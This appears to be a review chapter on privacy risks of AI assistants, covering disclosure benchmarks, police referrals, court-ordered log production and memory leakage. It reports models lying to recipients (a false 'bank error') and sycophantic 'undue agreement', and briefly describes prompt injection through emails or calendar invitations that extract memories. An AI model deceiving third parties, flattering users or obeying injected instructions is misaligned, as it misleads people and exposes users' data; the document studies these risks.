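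Even a message that leaves out private details may not protect them once the recipient asks why. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, had seven models write replies that protected the user's own secrets, then put two rounds of ordinary follow-up questions to them. On average, the questions increased exact disclosure of the secret by 8.3 points when the model had left it out, 11.8 points when it had described it vaguely, and only 3.9 points when it had substituted a false but plausible reason. Xiao and colleagues rank substitution first overall, but their score does not penalize a reply for deceiving its recipient. An assistant that blames the late rent on a bank error protects the user's secret by lying to her landlord. A developer should leave that choice to the user, who will bear the consequences of the lie.

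### Whose norms do the tests use?

Every score above depends on someone's judgement of what the assistant should have shared. The vet appointment was classed as something not to share, but the user had asked for the remaining items on her to-do list, and some people would be happy for Nora to have all twelve. Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that such judgements vary with culture, organisation and personal preference. Language models also had a large part in writing the newer tests. One generated variants of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the plots and secrets for Staab and colleagues. A high score may therefore partly reflect how closely an agent's output matches another model's idea of what is appropriate to share.

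Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, object to how machine-learning researchers have applied the theory. They reviewed nine works, including the form study, and concluded that none measured privacy against actual norms or applied Nissenbaum's procedure for judging whether a norm is legitimate. Researchers had used laws or survey answers in place of norms. But a law can permit what a norm forbids, such as photographing a stranger on a train, and individual preferences can conflict with a justified norm, as with public health reporting.

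Both substitutes appear in the form study. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues asked eight raters to judge what Americans in general would think, but the ratings were still eight people's opinions. All eight gave the top rating for necessity in only 16 of more than 700 combinations of data and form. The team settled on a looser rule, counting an item as necessary if no rater disagreed, and then let legal requirements override the raters. This increased the number of necessary items from 50 to 87 and left about a quarter of all combinations marked unsure.

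Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also complain that the form study reduces privacy to sharing no more than the task needs. An example in the study's own instructions to raters shows the problem. A partner's name is not necessary for signing a job contract, but giving it may let the partner join the employee's health insurance. A strict test of necessity would treat filling in the name as a leak, even though leaving it out would be undersharing by Gabriel and colleagues' definition.

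They overstate one criticism, that the earlier tests, including the form study, failed to account for changes in wording. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues did reword their forms, and found that the theory-based supervisor's decisions varied least.

Adapting the assistant to each user would avoid some of the disagreement. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tried this with their most reticent rater, who had said that a credit card application in the United States doesn't require a social security number. When they told the supervisor to share much less, leakage by that rater's standards fell from 0.17 to 0.01, but utility also fell, from 0.83 to 0.51. A developer also can't just ask people once how private they are. In *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), 169 participants set limits on what a human or AI delegate could share in various scenarios. On average, 36% of a person's judgements about how much detail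 to allow differed from one scenario to another.

Personal settings, like consent, can fail to protect non-users. If a user is indiscreet, an assistant that follows that user's preferences perfectly does not protect the partner with the clinic appointment. The invented people in the form study all lived in the United States, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues concede that adapting to individuals and cultures may require going beyond contextual integrity.

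Shvartzshnaider and Duddu are right that the tests measure how well an assistant follows a given set of rules, which somebody still has to justify. This is useful to measure, because an assistant that can't follow a stated rule won't follow a better one. They propose that researchers, government representatives and industry professionals deliberate about norms, but they don't say how such a group would settle a disputed case. Their examples of whom to include also leave out the people whose information is at stake.

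### When the company tells the police

The chapter warns that some people have reason to distrust agents of the state. This warning now bears on AI companies too, because some of them pass users' conversations to the police without being asked. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that show the risks of reporting and of not reporting. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic reported messages in which she told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. She said she had used Claude as a diary, according to a Cybernews headline the paper cites. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. The following February, the account's owner killed eight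 people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Cheon and colleagues derived eight criteria for a justified referral from the rules under which American therapists and email providers may break confidentiality. For example, the harm must be serious, and a person must review the case first. Normally the danger should be imminent and the target identifiable, with a narrow exception for someone who is plainly preparing an attack. They compared 27 public documents from six American companies with the criteria that apply to company policy.

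Only OpenAI said that humans decide whether to refer a conversation, and only OpenAI had a notice limiting referral to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. But its privacy policy allowed sharing with governments for broader purposes, including the protection of property, and OpenAI did not say whether the notice or the policy takes precedence. Anthropic's policy covered serious harm to people or property. Google's mentioned the rights, property and safety of Google, its users and the public. None of the six specified the facts that would trigger a referral.

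The study supports the chapter's warning only in part. Cheon and colleagues read documents and surveyed no users, so they cannot show which groups fear referral most. Their starting point, that conversations with an assistant are private unless someone justifies an exception, is a moral choice, not a norm they observed. The best support comes from suicide research they cite, which found that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians. A referral meant to protect one person may therefore discourage others from disclosing such thoughts. Cheon and colleagues recommend referring people at risk of suicide to crisis or emergency services that can reduce the risk, and keeping police referrals for threats to others. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, while the other five companies' documents do not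 rule this out.

Developers could similarly let users choose who receives their information in the chapter's example of a medical emergency. An assistant cannot consult a user who has collapsed, so it would have to ask her beforehand. She might allow it to send her location and medical history to an ambulance service and nobody else. Her permission would cover only what the assistant does on her behalf, not what the company discloses. At least four of the six companies say they may report conversations to the authorities on their own judgement, and none says it would tell her afterwards.

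## Handling what an assistant remembers and infers

An assistant with persistent memory keeps information from one conversation or task to the next. A user can tell it once that she is vegetarian, or what an ambulance crew may know about her, and rely on it to remember, possibly for years. Gabriel and colleagues expected assistants to have this kind of memory and thought it would make them far more useful, but warned that it would also give attackers more to target. Someone who steals two years of memories, rather than one conversation about a rash, may learn about the user's health, debts and marriage together.

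ChatGPT appears to create most of its memories about users without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. Only 4% followed a message containing a request such as "remember" or "store". About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% described the user's mental life, such as a fear of failure in big career decisions. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details unless the user asks, yet 35% of participants had health information in memory. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators on personal data only 73% of the time.

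### Device, provider or partner

The chapter compares three places to keep the data. If it stays on the user's phone or laptop, an attacker has to break into one device at a time, but may need only an unpatched security flaw or physical access. A thief gets physical access by stealing the device, and an abusive partner may already have it. If the provider keeps the data on its servers, the user has to trust the company's security and discretion, and a court may order the company to hand the data over. Storing the data with a partner company or subsidiary poses the same risks, and users may not realise it is there.

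Storing memories on the device protects them less than it appears to. Many assistants insert the stored memories as text before each new conversation, as Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) explain in *CIMemories*. If the model runs in a data centre, the assistant sends the memories there with every question, even if the original copy stays on the device. A trusted execution environment can then shield them from the operator's staff, within the limits described earlier.

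An attacker can hide instructions in an email or calendar invitation. An assistant that follows them may give away what it remembers, so the attacker may not need to break into the assistant's memory store.

### When a court wants the conversations

The chapter's warning about court orders came true about a year after publication. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission, and they want ChatGPT's conversations as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended that September.

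In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million logs with identifying details removed. She refused to reconsider in December because OpenAI had not shown that users' privacy was at risk with the logs de-identified and a protective order in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's rejection of that offer and dismissed the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI therefore had to produce the whole sample in a combined action that covers 16 lawsuits, according to National Law Review (2026).

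In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Four months later the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). At the start of November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could settle claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

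If anything, Gabriel and colleagues understated the risk. They mention court orders as a possibility in some cases, but these orders covered millions of people who were not parties to the lawsuit, and most of their chats had nothing to do with it. De-identification and the protective order reduce the harm considerably, but they do less for someone whose story is recognisable without a name, or for a sister whose divorce appears in somebody else's chat. The orders concerned conversation logs, but a court could also demand lists of memories. The safest protection is for the provider to store less, because once a lawsuit has begun, it may have a legal duty to keep data it would normally erase, even if the user deletes it.

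### Facts in the wrong context

An assistant with memory may repeat facts outside the context in which the user disclosed them. For example, a user might mention her suspended licence while asking for legal advice, and months later the assistant might include it in a letter to her landlord. This is a more common problem than having those memories stolen or produced in court, which will happen to few users.

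CIMemories tests for this. Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people, each with about 147 remembered facts, and gave each person about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 judged which facts each task needed and which would be inappropriate to share, answering once as someone very protective of privacy, once as a pragmatist and once as someone unconcerned. The team kept only the judgements on which all three agreed. The model under test then received all of a person's memories and wrote a message for each task. In one message, a model told a landlord that the state nursing board had suspended the user's licence. In another, it gave the employer's benefits office the case number of the user's divorce.

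The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed where it shouldn't have at least once across five attempts at every task. Qwen-3 32B, an open Chinese model, had the highest rate, at 69.1%. GPT-5's rate was 25.1%. GPT-4o had the lowest, at 14.8%, but it included only 43.9% of the facts the tasks needed.

A rate of 69% does not mean that 69% of messages contain a leak, because leaks accumulate across tasks, as they did in Staab and colleagues' sequences of tasks. GPT-5 had revealed only 0.1% of facts inappropriately after one task, but 9.6% after 40 tasks with one attempt at each. A fact with an independent 1% chance of leaking in each response has a chance of $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of leaking at least once in 100 responses. A user who writes several messages a day through an assistant would reach 100 responses within weeks.

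GPT-5 usually identified which part of a person's life a task concerned but was less reliable about the details. When writing to a university's financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3% of those it didn't need. The judging model counted only facts the message stated in full, not hints. The people were also fictional, and another language model set the standard for what was appropriate to share.

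In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how memory distorts a model's answers to the user herself. They tested 18 models on 500 samples, each containing a question and 4 to 16 memories. In 200 samples, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life could intrude on the answer, which they call cross-domain leakage. In another 200, a remembered belief could lead the model to agree with the user when it should have been objective. The remaining 100 tested whether models used relevant memories. In the first 400 samples, a model failed a sample if any of three answers was bad.

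The median failure rate was 53% for cross-domain leakage and 97% for undue agreement. Leakage ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. These rates describe hard cases because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure that favoured samples on which models failed, although people then checked every sample for realism. Undue agreement is more a problem of honesty than of privacy. Cross-domain leakage is closer to the chapter's concern because, although the user is only reading her own information, she may forward the answer or someone beside her may see it.

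### Keeping memories in their place

Telling the model to be careful has limited value here, as it did with inbox messages. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, it revealed fewer inappropriate facts but also fewer necessary ones. Researchers have therefore tried changing which memories the model sees and how they are arranged. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted memories under headings such as health, finance and housing, and let the sorting model add its own headings. The table compares this method with two kinds of filter, all tested on PersistBench.

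| Remedy | Cross-domain leakage | Failure to use relevant memories |
|---|---|---|
| Sort memories by domain (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% to about 47% | 23.3% to 20.7% |
| Show only memories whose wording resembles the question (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% to 24.4% | 23.3% to 71.3% |
| Have another model choose the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% to 31% | 19% to 27% |

Sorting memories by domain takes few resources and doesn't make the assistant less useful, but most of the leakage remains. It works poorly for memories that belong to several domains, such as a career break for medical treatment. It would also do little for GPT-5's letter to the financial aid office, because the necessary and unnecessary facts would all be filed under finance. Undue agreement barely changed, falling from 96.5% to about 95%.

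Training has achieved larger reductions, so far in small models. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method in which each fact in a set of invented tasks is labelled as one to share or withhold, and the model writes a reason for each label. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one given the reasons for sharing and the other the reasons for withholding, and the model learns to favour wording that both rate as likely. After 48 tasks on CIMemories, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way had a violation rate below 5%, compared with about 26% before training and 21% with an earlier method. The improvement was smaller on a separate test of tool-using agents, where the same model's leakage fell from 56.6% to 47.1%.

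Later training can also make a model less discreet. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that a model tuned to be more helpful may start revealing remembered details unprompted, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A developer who trains for discretion should therefore repeat the privacy tests after every later round of tuning, including rounds unrelated to privacy.

Storing fewer facts also helps. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added facts to GPT-5's memory beyond those a task needed, violations rose steadily and the messages became no more complete. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise advise developers to keep inappropriate memories out of the store, which works only if someone can recognise them when they arrive.

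### What the assistant works out

An assistant can also infer information that nobody gave it, and Gabriel and colleagues distinguish several ways in which such inferences can be objectionable. Suppose an assistant concludes from a user's shopping that she is pregnant. The conclusion is accurate and intrusive if she is pregnant and has told no one. It is false if she was only buying for a friend. It is accurate but unwarranted if she is pregnant but the assistant guessed it from a single bottle of vitamins, because the same reasoning would be wrong about many other customers.

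The chapter leaves several questions open. One is whether an assistant may pass inferred data to others at all and, if so, what evidence it should need first and how it should show the recipient that the data is inferred. Another is how users can find out what an assistant assumes about them. Developers currently pay little attention to marking inferences. The September 2025 ChatGPT memory template that Mireshghallah and colleagues used introduces the whole list as inferred from past conversations and adds that "these represent factual and contextual knowledge about the user", so a model given the list cannot tell a guess from something the user said.

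An inference can do harm even if the assistant never states it. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, imagine a cancer survivor in a country where the law lets him keep a past diagnosis from insurers. He tells a chatbot he fears the cancer will return. When he later asks it to help with an insurance form, it draws on that memory and mentions regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software rates him a higher risk. Because the form never mentions cancer, a filter searching for that word would have let the form through.

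It is also possible that no one at the insurer learned anything about him. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) count inference as a way of gaining access to personal information, and argue that software can harm people by using such information even when no human sees it. Their argument strengthens the case for Datta's proposal to add the recipient's use of information to contextual integrity.

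### Secrets that no single memory contains

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies inferences that an assistant can make only by combining several conversations. In one of its examples, with details added here, a user asks her assistant in March to note an appointment on 14 May. In April she mentions that she booked it with the code WR-7. Later she pastes in a page from a public directory that lists WR-7 as an alcohol counselling programme at a particular clinic. Each detail is harmless by itself, but together they show where she will be on 14 May and why. If she then asks for a note telling her manager that she will be away that day, the assistant may include the reason to be helpful.

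Yang and colleagues' benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases. In each, the full history of sessions links a person to a sensitive service or attribute, a place and a date. No single session reveals this secret, and the final task doesn't require it. They ran the sessions through six memory systems and had the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answer from what each system retrieved. They counted a case as a disclosure only if at least two of three answers stated the entire secret.

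Although its instructions told it not to volunteer private facts, the model disclosed the secret in 22.9% of cases when it had the full history. All six memory systems lowered that rate, to between 5.9% and 13.9%. Lost or unretrieved pieces may explain part of the drop, but not all of it. One system, A-Mem, supplied the service, place and date in every trial, and the model still disclosed fewer secrets than it did with the full history. Memory systems also led to new disclosures. Of the 40 secrets disclosed with A-Mem, 15 were ones the model had not disclosed with the full history. No model in the study had more than 31 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to leading assistants.

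Deleting one of the facts is a difficult remedy because the assistant would have to choose which one before there was any secret to protect. In March, the date 14 May revealed nothing sensitive by itself. The user needs the date for her calendar and the code to check in, and the assistant can look up the directory again because it is public. If it deletes only the date, the other records still connect her to alcohol counselling at that clinic. Deleting everything after the note has gone out is too late, because her manager already has the information.

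Yang and colleagues also show that disclosure depends on the links between facts as well as the facts themselves. They replaced the names and codes that tied records together with unrelated labels, then looked only at cases where the service, place and date all remained visible. In those cases, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT. A check for sensitive words would have found the same words before and after the change. Masking every personal detail stopped disclosure completely, but with A-Mem the share of tasks completed fell from 20.2% to 5.2%.

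Checking the finished message worked best. A separate model with a list of the information each task permitted removed everything else from the message. Disclosure with A-Mem fell from 13.9% to zero without reducing task completion. Goel and Gurevych's redacting model had no such list. A check at this stage can catch a combination of details that nobody could have foreseen when the assistant stored them. In MemJoin, though, the researchers supplied the list. Outside a test, the developer needs another source for it, which brings back the problem of whose norms to apply.

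Users can't easily do the checking themselves. Dash and colleagues built a tool that warns a user when a question is likely to produce a sensitive memory and suggests a safer wording. More than 94% of the rewordings kept the sensitive detail from being tied to the user. But a tool that works on one question at a time would probably miss the counselling appointment. ChatGPT lets people review and delete their stored memories, but here the list would show only a date, a code and a directory entry, and the user would have no obvious reason to delete any of them. To show her what the assistant assumes, a developer would also have to display its conclusions and the facts behind them, no later than when a conclusion appears in a draft.
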